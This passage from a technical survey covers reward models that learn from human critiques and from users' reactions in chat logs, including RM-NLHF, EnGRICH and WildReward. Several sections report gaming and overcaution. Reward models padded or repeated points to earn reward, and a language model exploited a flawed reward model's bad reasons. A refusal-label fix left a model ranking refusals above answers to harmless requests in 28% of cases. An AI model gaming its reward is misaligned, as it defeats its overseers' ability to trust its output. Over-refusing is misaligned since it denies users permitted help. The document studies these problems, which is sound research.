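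The rates also depend on the measure. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a flawed share of 12.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on HelpSteer3, less than half the figure above. Gemini 3 Pro combined the annotators' reasons into one reference explanation, then judged whether each critique covered the decisive factors. Extra points did not count against a critique, whereas they lower the score in the other measure. Gemini 3 Pro had a flawed share of only 5.6%, but it was judging its own critiques against references it had written.

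*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two models chose the same response as the annotators, but only one gave similar reasons. A user asked for advertisements for "Tips" of at most 100 characters, using the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress. The annotators preferred response B. They noted that response A left out the product name, used hashtags and exceeded 100 characters, and that B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B. o3 found three of these four points. o3-mini found none, and praised B's emoji and its heading "Under 100 Characters" without checking the length of A's advertisements.

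### Matching the model's points with a person's

To reward good critiques, a developer needs an automatic way to recognise them. Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand and tested several methods on them. When they asked GPT-5 mini whether each critique was accurate, it agreed with their labels on 24 of the 49, no better than chance. When they also gave it a human critique and asked whether the main points matched, it agreed on 42. With the same change, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 36 to 45. Both models were much more accurate when they had a human critique to compare against, though 49 examples are too few to give a precise error rate.

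Their training method, RM-NLHF, therefore adds a process reward for matching the human critique. GPT-5 mini lists the core points in both critiques, meaning reasons strong enough to justify the choice by themselves. A match must concern the same response and give the same judgement of it. Precision is the share of the model's core points that match, and recall is the share of the person's core points that the model found. The two combine into

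F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The process reward is 1 if F1 is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. For a human critique with two core points, the results could be:

| Model's core points | Matches | Precision | Recall | F1 | Process reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |

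The last row shows why precision matters. In early experiments with recall alone, the reward model learned to list a huge number of points so that some would match. With F1, it eventually learned to repeat the same point over and over, so Wang and colleagues told the matching model to score any critique that repeats itself as 0.

The full reward for an assessment is

R = 1 + λ · R_process if the choice is correct

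R = 0 if the choice is wrong

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. An assessment in the wrong format gets −1.

The bonus gives the model something to learn even when it chooses correctly in all eight assessments. With an outcome reward alone, they would all score 1 and none would be above average. With λ = 0.5 and three sound critiques, the average is 1.19. Those three score 0.31 above it and the other five score 0.19 below, so training favours the sound critiques.

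### Should a lucky guess earn anything?

RM-NLHF still pays 1 for a correct choice with a poor critique. Two other methods pay nothing.

Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply the outcome reward by a score for the reward model's reasons, a method later work calls RC-GRPO. GPT-5 splits each human critique into separate concrete reasons, and another language model matches these one to one with the reward model's reasons. The score is average precision, which is higher when matching reasons come earlier in the model's list. Suppose a person gave four reasons and the model gives three. The score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4, or about 0.42, if the model's first and third reasons match, and (1/2 + 2/3) / 4, or about 0.29, if its second and third match.

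R-Align is stricter, paying 1 if both the choice and the explanation pass and 0 otherwise.

| Method | Wrong choice | Correct choice, no points match | Correct choice, all points match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| RM-NLHF | 0 | 1 | 1 + λ |
| RC-GRPO | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| R-Align | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The strict methods remove the incentive to guess, but they also give no reward for a good reason that is missing from the reference. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that it is small in practice because strong models' explanations usually agree with the reference. However, that agreement could also mean that strong models share the same habits.

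Both teams found that training on outcomes alone can make critiques worse. Wang, Liu and colleagues' model recovered 25.1% of the annotators' reasons on HelpSteer3 before training. Outcome-only training lowered this to 21.1%, while their combined reward raised it to 37.2%. The share of the model's reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% with outcome-only training and fell almost to zero with the combined reward. On creative writing, with different annotators, the combined reward mainly prevented a decline. The model recovered 23.9% of the reasons before training, 16.8% after outcome-only training and 25.3% with the combined reward.

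Lai and colleagues found the same pattern with a 14-billion-parameter model. Its flawed share on HelpSteer3 rose from 40.0% to 46.9% with outcome-only training and fell to 29.2% with R-Align. With an 8-billion-parameter model, outcome-only training changed the flawed share only slightly, from 45.8% to 44.6%, while R-Align lowered it to 34.6%.

Better reasons also led to better choices in the RC-GRPO experiments. A 14-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on two benchmarks rose from 76.8% with outcome-only training to 82.9%, and a 30-billion-parameter model's rose from 80.3% to 84.6%. The choice still had to be rewarded too, because when Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the model began to make choices that contradicted its own reasoning.

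R-Align's results are less direct evidence about human feedback. Most of its training pairs had no human critique, so Gemini 3 Pro wrote explanations for those pairs after seeing which response was better. The reward model therefore learned partly from another model's explanations of people's choices.

### Predicting the process reward

Human critiques are expensive, and most preference datasets don't include any. In the main RM-NLHF experiment, only 36,255 of 164,062 training pairs had one. In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues gave the bonus to pairs with a human critique and used the outcome reward for the rest. This worked worse than using the outcome reward for every pair. They suspect that the two kinds of reward gave conflicting signals.

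They therefore trained a second network, MetaRM, to predict the reward. It has the same architecture as the generative reward model, but its last layer outputs a single number. Its input is the prompt, the two responses and the reward model's critique. On pairs with a human critique, training minimises the squared error between MetaRM's output M and the reward R from the matching procedure.

MetaRM is a scalar reward model that maps text directly to a number, with no intermediate list of points. It takes a critique as input and scores that critique rather than a response. The human-written critique is not an input and affects only the target that MetaRM learns to predict.

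A pair without a human critique still has a label showing which response people preferred. A correct choice receives a reward of 1 plus a bonus of max(0, M − 1), and a wrong choice receives 0.

This rule probably makes the bonus too small for difficult pairs. Squared error trains MetaRM to predict an average, just as it did for the 2021 inference network. If c is the probability that the choice is correct, and p is the probability that the critique is sound given a correct choice, the best prediction is

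M = c (1 + λp)

With λ = 0.5 and p = 0.7, if MetaRM assigns full confidence to the choice being correct (c = 1), M is 1.35 and the bonus is 0.35, the right average for such critiques. If c is only 0.8, M is 1.08 and the bonus falls to 0.08, even though the choice is already known to be correct during training. Below about c = 0.74, the bonus disappears. Predicting p separately for correct choices would avoid this, but Wang and colleagues do not report testing it.

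The critiques also change during training, so a MetaRM trained only on early ones becomes less accurate. Wang and colleagues therefore update it at every step, using new critiques of the pairs that have human ones. To test this, they hid half of the HelpSteer3 critiques and measured average accuracy over seven benchmarks:

| Reward on the pairs without critiques | 7-billion model | 8-billion model |
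|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 53.5% | 61.7% |
| Frozen MetaRM | 54.9% | 62.7% |
| Updated MetaRM | 55.5% | 63.6% |

The updated version did about as well as using human critiques for every pair. The test was favourable because both halves came from the same dataset.

A designer can also give a scalar model more information by specifying what it should judge. Wang and colleagues describe conditional reward models, which receive a list of qualities, score a response on each one and combine the scores using weights set by the designer. They consider this useful for tasks with clear criteria, such as writing database queries, but not for open conversation, where the designer can't list all the relevant qualities in advance.

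### What the process reward added

On the same seven benchmarks, the main 7-billion-parameter RM-NLHF model averaged 63.4%, compared with 57.6% for RM-R1 and 59.0% for RRM, two earlier generative reward models built on the same base. The same model trained on the same data without the process reward averaged 61.6%, so the process reward added about 1.9 points, less than half of the lead over RRM. It improved results on all seven benchmarks, which makes it less likely that the gain was luck.

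Wang and colleagues report a higher average, 64.8%, but it covers only six of the seven benchmarks, while the rows they compare it with cover all seven. The correction also weakens two of their other conclusions. Giving the bonus for wrong choices as well lowered the average by 0.6 points, not 2.0. Also training MetaRM on the pairs without critiques, using a rough target based on whether the choice was correct, lowered it by only 0.1 points.

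The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 73.0%, compared with 70.4% for RM-R1 at the same size and 74.6% for GPT-5. There is no version of this model without the process reward, so the contribution of the critiques is unknown.

The 7-billion-parameter RM-NLHF model writes critiques but still scored below a good scalar reward model. Skywork-Reward, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 68.7%, more than five points higher. The two models also differ in base model and training, so the gap doesn't show that critiques are harmful, only that they can't make up for every other difference between two reward models.

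On the HelpSteer3 validation set, RM-NLHF's critiques contained 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for the model trained on outcomes alone. "Incorrect" and "unusable" were more common in RM-NLHF's critiques, while "clear" and "comprehensive" were more common in the outcome-only model's.

### Turning critiques into checklists

*EnGRICH* (2026), by Li, Wang and colleagues, keeps a critique's separate points, which MetaRM compresses into one number. Its training set has 60,000 preference pairs, 12,000 of which have a human critique from HelpSteer3. Qwen3.7-Max, a large language model, turns these critiques into checklists of key points.

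Two helper models then learn from this material. The checklist writer reads a prompt and two responses and lists one to five points that a good critique should cover. It does not receive the human critique or the correct choice, so it also works on the other 48,000 pairs. The checker compares the reward model's critique with the checklist and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect.

In one example from the checker's instructions, the key point is "Response B's multiplication result is wrong". A critique that calls response B less detailed counts as missing this point, one that calls the calculation correct counts as "incorrect", and one that identifies the error and gives the right product counts as a match.

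If m points match, u are missing and e are incorrect, then precision is m / (m + e) and recall is m / (m + u + e). Their F1, which Li and colleagues call Keypoint-F1, simplifies to

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

With three matches, one missing point and one incorrect one, q = 6 / (6 + 1 + 2), or about 0.67. If the critique had left out the last point instead of getting it wrong, q would be 6 / 8 = 0.75. A false statement therefore lowers q more than an omission does.

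A correct choice earns 1 + 0.5q, so this critique earns 1.33. Unlike in RM-NLHF, the bonus is graded and has no threshold.

Claims that aren't on the checklist have no effect on q, even if they are false. A reward model could exploit this by making as many claims as possible, as it did when Wang and colleagues rewarded recall. There is no sign that this happened with q, since the model's assessments were about as long as those from the other methods.

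### Learning when every choice is wrong

EnGRICH also uses the checklist when all eight assessments of a pair choose the wrong response. They all score 0, so the reward model would learn nothing from the pair. EnGRICH then picks one assessment at random and has the reward model revise it, showing it the checklist and the checker's marks but not the correct choice. If the revised assessment chooses the correct response, it replaces the original.

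If the revision earns 1.33, the group average becomes 0.17, which puts the revision 1.17 above average and the other seven assessments 0.17 below average. Training makes the reward model more likely to produce the revised text when given only the prompt and the two candidates, so the finished model does not need a checklist.

The checklist writer keeps learning too. For each pair without a human critique, it writes four checklists, and the checker uses each one to score the same eight critiques. A checklist earns more if it gives higher scores to critiques with correct choices than to those with wrong ones. For each such pair of critiques, the checklist's reward is

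log σ(q_correct − q_wrong)

where σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. If the scores are 0.8 and 0.3, the reward is −0.47. If they are the other way round, it is −0.97. On the pairs with human critiques, the checklist must also rank the critiques in the same order as the checklist derived from the human one.

### Does the structure explain the gain?

Li and colleagues compared EnGRICH with other methods on seven benchmarks, using two base models. The last four rows of the table are averages of the published scores for versions of EnGRICH with one part removed.

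| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Outcome reward only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| RC-GRPO | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |
| EnGRICH without guided revision | 68.3 | 69.3 |
| EnGRICH without the key-point bonus | 66.9 | 68.2 |
| EnGRICH with no checklists on the 48,000 pairs | 67.2 | 67.4 |
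| EnGRICH with a frozen checklist writer | 66.2 | 66.7 |

EnGRICH beat RM-NLHF by about three points with both base models. Guided revision accounted for about one of those points. The other two came from a system that, like RM-NLHF, gives a bonus for good critiques when the choice is correct.

EnGRICH's advantage depended on adapting its checklists to new data. When Li and colleagues stopped the checklist writer from learning after its initial training on human critiques, EnGRICH did no better than RM-NLHF, and with Gemma3-12B it fell below outcome-only training. This frozen version still used checklists, the key-point bonus and guided revision.

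On HelpSteer3, the source of the human critiques, Qwen3-4B scored 77.1 whether or not the writer was frozen. On RewardBench 2, which covers areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety, freezing the writer lowered the score from 65.4 to 58.9. This is probably because a writer trained only on HelpSteer3 produces poor checklists for unfamiliar tasks, and a bonus for following a poor checklist trains the model to judge by the wrong criteria.

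The comparison between EnGRICH and RM-NLHF has a weakness similar to that of the 2021 comparison between structured and direct methods, because the two systems differ in more than their structure. The checklist writer also learned from the 48,000 pairs without critiques, while MetaRM learned only from those with critiques. When Wang and colleagues trained MetaRM on both kinds of data, it did not improve. Correct choices may therefore be more useful for improving a checklist than for improving a single score, but the two experiments used different models and training targets. A fairer test would train a MetaRM on the same rankings of critiques as the checklist writer.

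Li and colleagues also ran the competing methods themselves. They trained RM-NLHF with 12,000 human critiques, a third of the number in the original work. RC-GRPO needs a human critique for every pair, so it trained on only a fifth of the data that the outcome-only model used, which makes its nearly equal score with Qwen3-4B a fairly good result. The published table gives no margins of error, and the comparisons include no outside check that each rival was set up as well as it could be. A lead of three points with both base models is still decent evidence for the EnGRICH system as a whole.

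When Li and colleagues increased the number of human critiques from none to 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000, while keeping all 60,000 choices, the reward model's accuracy and the quality of its critiques both improved. Training the model simply to imitate the human critiques was much less useful, and it made Qwen3-4B worse than it had been without training.

Even after EnGRICH training, flawed critiques still accompanied 28.1% of correct choices with Qwen3-4B and 17.1% with Gemma3-12B, by a measure based on RM-NLHF's. Without the key-point bonus, the figures were 34.2% and 25.8%.

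### Do better critiques lead to better language models?

Reward models are mainly used to train other language models. A generative reward model compares two responses at a time, so Wang and colleagues and Li and colleagues used tournaments to turn these comparisons into rewards. The language model writes several responses to a prompt, and each response is eliminated after two losses. In Li and colleagues' version with eight responses, the winner gets a reward of 1, the last-placed response gets 0, and the others get evenly spaced rewards in between.

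Lai and colleagues found that accuracy alone poorly predicted how well this training would go. They used two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had almost the same accuracy on HelpSteer3 (74.1% and 74.7%) but flawed shares of 40.0% and 59.0%. A language model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests, while one trained with RRM-32B got much worse even though its reward kept rising. This suggests that it had learned to exploit the reward model's bad reasons.

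Across the reward models tested, the accuracy of their choices on HelpSteer3 correlated at 0.37 with the performance of the language models trained with them. The share of pairs with both a correct choice and a sound explanation correlated at 0.95. The pattern was similar on two other benchmarks. The analysis covers only a handful of related reward models, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is large.

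Wang and colleagues trained one language model with RM-NLHF and another with the outcome-only reward model. Four other language models compared the two models' responses. On average, they preferred the RM-NLHF model's response in 52.3% of cases and the other model's in 39.4%, and the rest were ties. The RM-NLHF model's responses were also shorter, so the preference for them was not due to longer responses.

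The two reward models differed most clearly on code. When each model picked the best of eight programs, RM-NLHF's choices passed their tests 86.0% of the time. The outcome-only model's choices passed 75.0% of the time, slightly less than the 77.1% for programs generated without any selection. The tests check whether the programs work by running them, so this result does not depend on another language model's judgment.

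Li and colleagues used a similarly objective test, IFEval, in which a program can check whether a model followed the instructions. Their language model followed 84.8% of the prompts correctly before training. The share fell to 83.7% after training with the outcome-only reward model and 84.1% with RM-NLHF, but rose to 87.1% with EnGRICH.

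## Can rewards be learned from the comments users make in ordinary chats?

Rewards can be learned from users' comments in ordinary chats to a useful degree. WildReward, a reward model trained on users' reactions in chat logs, scores about as well as some good 2024 models trained on comparisons, though it trails a 2025 one. Researchers still disagree about whether to use the wording of a complaint or only the fact that the user complained.

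### The next message as a label

Suppose an assistant edits a file and the user replies, "no, I meant the other file". The reply is a new instruction and also shows that the assistant's last response was wrong. A program can store the conversation, the response and a low score as a training example without asking the user for a rating. The user is usually just trying to get something done, unlike a paid annotator writing a critique.

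In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend extracted more than 170,000 pieces of feedback from chats. They distinguished praise from four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error without correcting it, correcting an error, and asking for clarification.

How common such feedback is depends on what counts as feedback. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi et al., 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The model judged that 82% expressed no clear opinion of the previous response, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu et al., 2025) also counts messages that refine a request. By that definition, about 36% of follow-ups in WildChat contain feedback, but under 2% are praise.

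"Could you label y-axis in this plot?" is a typical borderline case between criticism of an answer and a new request. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) treats it as a sign that the first plot fell short, but the user may have been happy with the plot and thought of the next step.

Only the user knows whether a response disappointed them. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) took 107 conversations in which users had marked the ChatGPT responses that disappointed them, and tested whether a model could identify those responses from the user's next message. Their measure averages a detector's precision over stricter and looser thresholds, and random guessing scores 17.8%. The best detector that read only the next message scored 33.1%, and GPT-5.1 scored about 26%. When GPT-5.1 also received the previous response, its score fell to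 about 20%, apparently in part because it mistook changes of topic for dissatisfaction. The dataset is small, but the results suggest that many disappointed users don't show it in their next message.

When a user doesn't comment on a response, it is hard to tell whether they were satisfied. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) models a reaction, such as copying a response, as depending on both whether the user liked the response and how inclined they were to react. Complaints similarly depend on both disappointment and the inclination to complain. If 30% of responses are disappointing and half of those draw complaints, about 18% of the responses that draw no complaint are still disappointing.

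A clear reaction can also be a bad guide to quality. Users complain when a model correctly refuses a dangerous request, and Liu and colleagues found users praising models for harmful answers. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train a model on users' follow-up messages without a separate reward model, and warn that users could steer it towards unsafe behaviour.

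### How WildReward gets its labels

Peng and colleagues started with WildChat conversations in English and Chinese. They removed requests that needed images, outside documents or tools, along with very short exchanges and very long conversations. The language model gpt-oss-120b then read each follow-up and assigned the previous response to one of five categories:

| Category | Example of a follow-up | Training level |
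|---|---|---|
| Rejection | "You didn't answer my question." | 1 |
| Error correction | "I asked for Python, not C++." | 2 |
| Unclear | "Okay, next question." | Usually left out |
| Positive engagement | "Great point! What about the dynamic case?" | 3 |
| Satisfaction | "Thanks, this solves it." | 4 |

Clear praise was rare, so Peng and colleagues also counted an unclear message as positive if it was close in meaning to a positive one within two turns. This added 12,310 positive examples, a 29% increase. They checked 20 cases by hand, and 90% supported the assumption.

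To correct for unjustified complaints, gpt-oss-120b checked whether each response with a negative label was a refusal and, if so, whether the request was harmful. Complaints about justified refusals no longer counted against the response. This corrected only about 572 labels.

After dropping the remaining unclear cases, Peng and colleagues had about 186,000 examples. Judging by the growth in the positive group, roughly 55,000 of these, or 29%, are positive. In the first sample of 10,000, praise made up only about 6% of the messages with a clear opinion, so most positive labels must rest on weaker evidence than explicit praise.

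Some labels may not reflect the user's opinion. When a user's message is unclear, the labelling instructions allow gpt-oss-120b to judge the response directly, giving a good response a positive label and a poor one the lowest label. Peng and colleagues do not report how often this happened. No person had to compare responses to train WildReward, but it may have learned partly from another model's judgments.

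### Four levels instead of pairs

WildReward's input is the conversation so far, the user's request and the response. The user's follow-up only determines the training label, so the trained model can score a new response before any user has reacted to it, unlike the 2021 inference network, which needed a message every time.

The training method is ordinal regression, which predicts ordered categories. For each response, the model estimates three probabilities: that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The loss for one example is

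L = −Σₖ [1(y > k) log P(y > k | x) + 1(y ≤ k) log(1 − P(y > k | x))]

where k runs from 1 to 3, and 1(·) equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The score is

R(x) = 1 + P(y > 1 | x) + P(y > 2 | x) + P(y > 3 | x)

which is the average label the model expects. If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. The loss is 0.72 if the user's reaction was positive engagement (level 3) and 3.32 if it was a rejection (level 1).

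Ordinary regression on the numbers 1 to 4 would treat the step from rejection to correction as equal to the step from engagement to satisfaction. Ordinal regression avoids this assumption during training, but each step still adds one point to the final score.

In pairwise training, a Bradley-Terry model learns only from the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Because both responses in a pair normally answer the same request, training does not determine whether a response scoring 3 on one request is better than a response scoring 2 on another. Ordinal regression instead ties every score to the same four levels. It also suits chat logs, where a user normally reacts to one response without seeing an alternative.

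But pairwise training has the advantage that the difficulty of the request cancels out. If users complain more about code than about poems, an ordinal model can reduce its loss by giving all code low scores, without learning to recognise good code.

Peng and colleagues report that WildReward did better than models trained on pairs at separating 948 WildChat responses to different requests into those that users liked and disliked. However, a model that had only learned which requests lead to complaints would also do well on this test.

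### How good is the finished model?

Standard benchmarks avoid that problem because the reward model chooses between responses to the same request. The table compares the 8-billion-parameter WildReward with two models trained on pairs. The first, INF-ORM, is one of the 70-billion-parameter models in Peng and colleagues' comparison. The second, from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), was not in their comparison but starts from the same language model as WildReward, Qwen3-8B.

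| Accuracy (%) | WildReward, 8B | INF-ORM, 70B | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 95.1 | 93.7 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5 | 92.1 | 91.9 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4 | 80.0 | 85.7 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7 | 54.0 | 70.1 |
| PPE, human preference | 62.5 | 64.2 | 70.6 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 64.4 | 75.1 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 | 73.4 |

WildReward beats the much larger INF-ORM on two of the seven tests and loses to Skywork-Reward-V2 on all of them. Its best result is on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can pick the correct response despite misleading differences in style. It nearly matches Skywork-Reward-V2 there, even though Skywork-Reward-V2 trained on 26 million pairs, about 140 times as many examples as WildReward. Peng and colleagues suggest that users complain about long, polished answers that turn out to be wrong, which would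 teach the model not to rely on polish.

WildReward also worked as a training signal. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated eight responses to each prompt, WildReward selected the best and the worst, and training made the best one more likely relative to the worst. Llama's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM, an older pairwise model, selected the responses.

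Collecting the same amount of data from more users improved results. WildReward did better when its examples came from ten times as many people, and Jin and colleagues found a similar advantage when they used data from 1,268 users rather than 10. This fits the suspicion that individual teachers' habits hampered the coloured-shapes network, although the models and tasks are very different.

### What 572 labels changed

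Peng and colleagues retrained the 4-billion-parameter WildReward, leaving out one of their two cleaning steps each time. The table gives the model's accuracy on the normal part of RM-Bench. In the fourth column, the right choice is to refuse a sensitive request, and in the last it is to answer a harmless one.

| Training data | Chat | Maths | Should refuse | Should answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 79.3 | 75.6 | 90.4 | 72.0 |
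| Without the extra positive labels | 77.3 | 73.6 | 68.3 | 77.5 |
| Without the refusal check | 80.0 | 74.6 | 28.5 | 97.0 |
| Without either | 77.0 | 74.5 | 39.7 | 95.5 |

The refusal check changed about 0.3% of the labels but raised accuracy on sensitive requests by 62 points. Liu and colleagues estimate that refusals make up less than 1% of responses in WildChat, so a few hundred wrong labels can be a large share of what a model learns about refusals.

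The check also lowered accuracy on harmless requests by 25 points, which Peng and colleagues don't discuss. The repaired model ranks a refusal above an answer in 28% of the cases where the answer should rank higher. The trade is probably worthwhile, but a model this sensitive to a few hundred labels needs a separate source of safety data.

### Does the wording of a complaint help?

WildReward reduces every comment to a level. Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint could improve training further. They had GPT-4o-mini find negative feedback in WildChat and in LMSYS, a collection of chats from a site where people compare models. GPT-4o-mini then wrote two replacements for each disappointing response, one "from scratch" using only the user's request and one that also used the original response and the complaint.

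They trained two small language models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 of these replacements at a time. GPT-4 graded the models' answers to MTBench, a set of 80 short two-turn questions, and to 500 longer, harder questions from WildBench.

| Model and source of chats | MTBench, from scratch | MTBench, with complaint | WildBench, from scratch | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
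| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped in three of four cases on MTBench and hurt in all four on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to guess what users leave unsaid may follow these requests less closely.

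They also used a reward model to compare the replacements directly. On the LMSYS chats, the replacement written with the complaint won 19% of the time when the reward model was given just the original request, and 48% when it was also given the complaint. On WildChat, the figures were 9% and 44%.

### Judges that miss the correction

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that such comparisons hide the value of feedback. So that they would know the right answer, they had Gemini 3 Flash insert four kinds of error into o3's responses to 500 difficult prompts, which produced 2,000 flawed responses. One error removed the condition from a database command, so that it would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. For each error, Gemini 3 Flash also wrote a short complaint that explained how to fix it.

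Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B, then revised each response with and without the complaint. Both revisions started from the same flawed response, so the complaint was the only difference. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints from chat logs.

A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had dealt with the complaint. In a separate test, it compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. The last column covers only the cases where just the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem, so Gemini should always have preferred that revision.

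| Errors and reviser | Fixed without complaint | Fixed with complaint | Judge preferred the fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Inserted, Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Real chats, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34.0% |
| Real chats, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54.0% |

The judge did worst on problems that Gemini 3 Flash could not fix alone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that a model tends to miss the same errors when judging as when revising. They also found that in revisions made without feedback, a larger share of the changes were to style, which the judge seemed to reward.

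The evidence from inserted errors is strong because human annotators mostly agreed with the judge about which of these errors a revision had fixed (Cohen's kappa was 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For the real chats, kappa was only 0.24. The 34% in the table is much less certain than the 54.6%, because the judge may have been wrong about which revisions belonged in that group.

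### Which claims are compatible?

A complaint can be very useful for fixing the response it refers to but still be poor training data for a model that serves everyone. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the comment improves that person's recipe. Training on the revised recipe teaches the model to give vegan recipes to people who didn't ask for them. Before their test on real chats, Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed such personal complaints, which left only 47.9% of the feedback. Liu and colleagues did not filter them out.

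The detector was also weak. In a test on hand-labelled conversations, only 30% of the messages that GPT-4o-mini classified as negative feedback were negative. In another test, 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback of any kind. Many of the messages treated as complaints in the training data may have been ordinary requests, so some of the noise in the data probably comes from the extraction rather than from the users.

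Biased judging explains part of the disagreement. The rise from 19% to 48% in Liu and colleagues' comparison shows how much a scorer can undervalue a correction when it doesn't know what the user wanted. But 48% is still no better than an even split. The version written with the complaint may also have been worse because it started with a weak model's response, while the from-scratch version was written without it.

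Nobody has shown that biased judging caused the losses on WildBench. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to training, but they did not train any models. GPT-4 also graded MTBench, where using the complaints mostly helped, so a general bias against feedback can't explain both results.

In a third test, Jin and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrite disappointing WildChat responses, either with the user's feedback or from scratch, and then trained it to prefer the rewrites. Of the judges in the three rows, only the first had access to the user's earlier conversations.

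| Win rate or score | Before training | Rewrites from scratch | Rewrites with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference, judged for a particular user | 32.5 | 46.3 | 52.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 20.9 | 34.7 | 35.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 21.3 | 50.0 | 51.2 |

Feedback added almost six points when the judge knew something about the user and about one point or less otherwise, which fits the view that much of the value of feedback is personal. Filtering had a larger effect. Training with feedback gained 23.4 points on the user-based test and 17.7 on the standard ones when a reward model removed bad rewrites and other low-quality examples, but only 2.5 and 3.3 without that filtering.

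### What a single label leaves out

A user who writes "No, I meant the other file" is telling the assistant what was wrong and what to do instead. If a program stores that comment only as "negative", it keeps what the 2021 study calls the sentiment but loses the features. The label no longer shows whether the assistant chose the wrong file, made a bad edit or was too slow, so a reward model has to infer this by comparing thousands of other disliked responses.

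Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured a similar loss by giving the revising models less informative complaints:

| Complaint | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only states that the response is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Identifies the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Explains the fix | 95.6% | 80.8% |

A comment that said only "wrong" produced about a third of the improvement that a full explanation did. This test involved revising a single response, so the difference could be larger or smaller when training a reward model.

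A system can keep both the score implied by a user's reply and any correction the reply contains. In *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a judge model scores each response +1, 0 or −1 based on the user's reply. If the reply also contains a usable correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge writes a short hint for training. A reply like "thanks, looks good" produces only a score, so many more responses have scores than hints.

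## Does the feedback need to become a reward at all?

A model can learn from a comment without turning it into a reward, for example by training on a rewrite that follows the comment's advice. Such methods have matched or beaten training on scores alone. But in a study with human-written comments, training on rewrites worked best when combined with a reward model.

### Two critiques, one score

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two critiques that could both become a reward of 0.8. One calls a response correct but redundant, and the other calls a response short but full of typos. The first response needs cutting and the second needs proofreading, but a training method that receives only the 0.8 treats them the same. Any rule that turns a comment into a single number has this problem, because it must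 give many different comments the same number.

A test-time experiment by Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, gives an idea of how much the lost text can matter. They took 500 maths problems that Qwen3-8B had failed four times and let it revise its answers, again with four attempts per problem:

| Information given to the model | Problems solved |
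|---|---|
| Only that the answer was wrong | 0% |
| Other failed attempts | 18.8% |
| A critique | 27.6% |
| Both | 30.4% |

A model with 235 billion parameters wrote the critiques, so part of the gain probably comes from its better knowledge of maths, which a score could not have conveyed.

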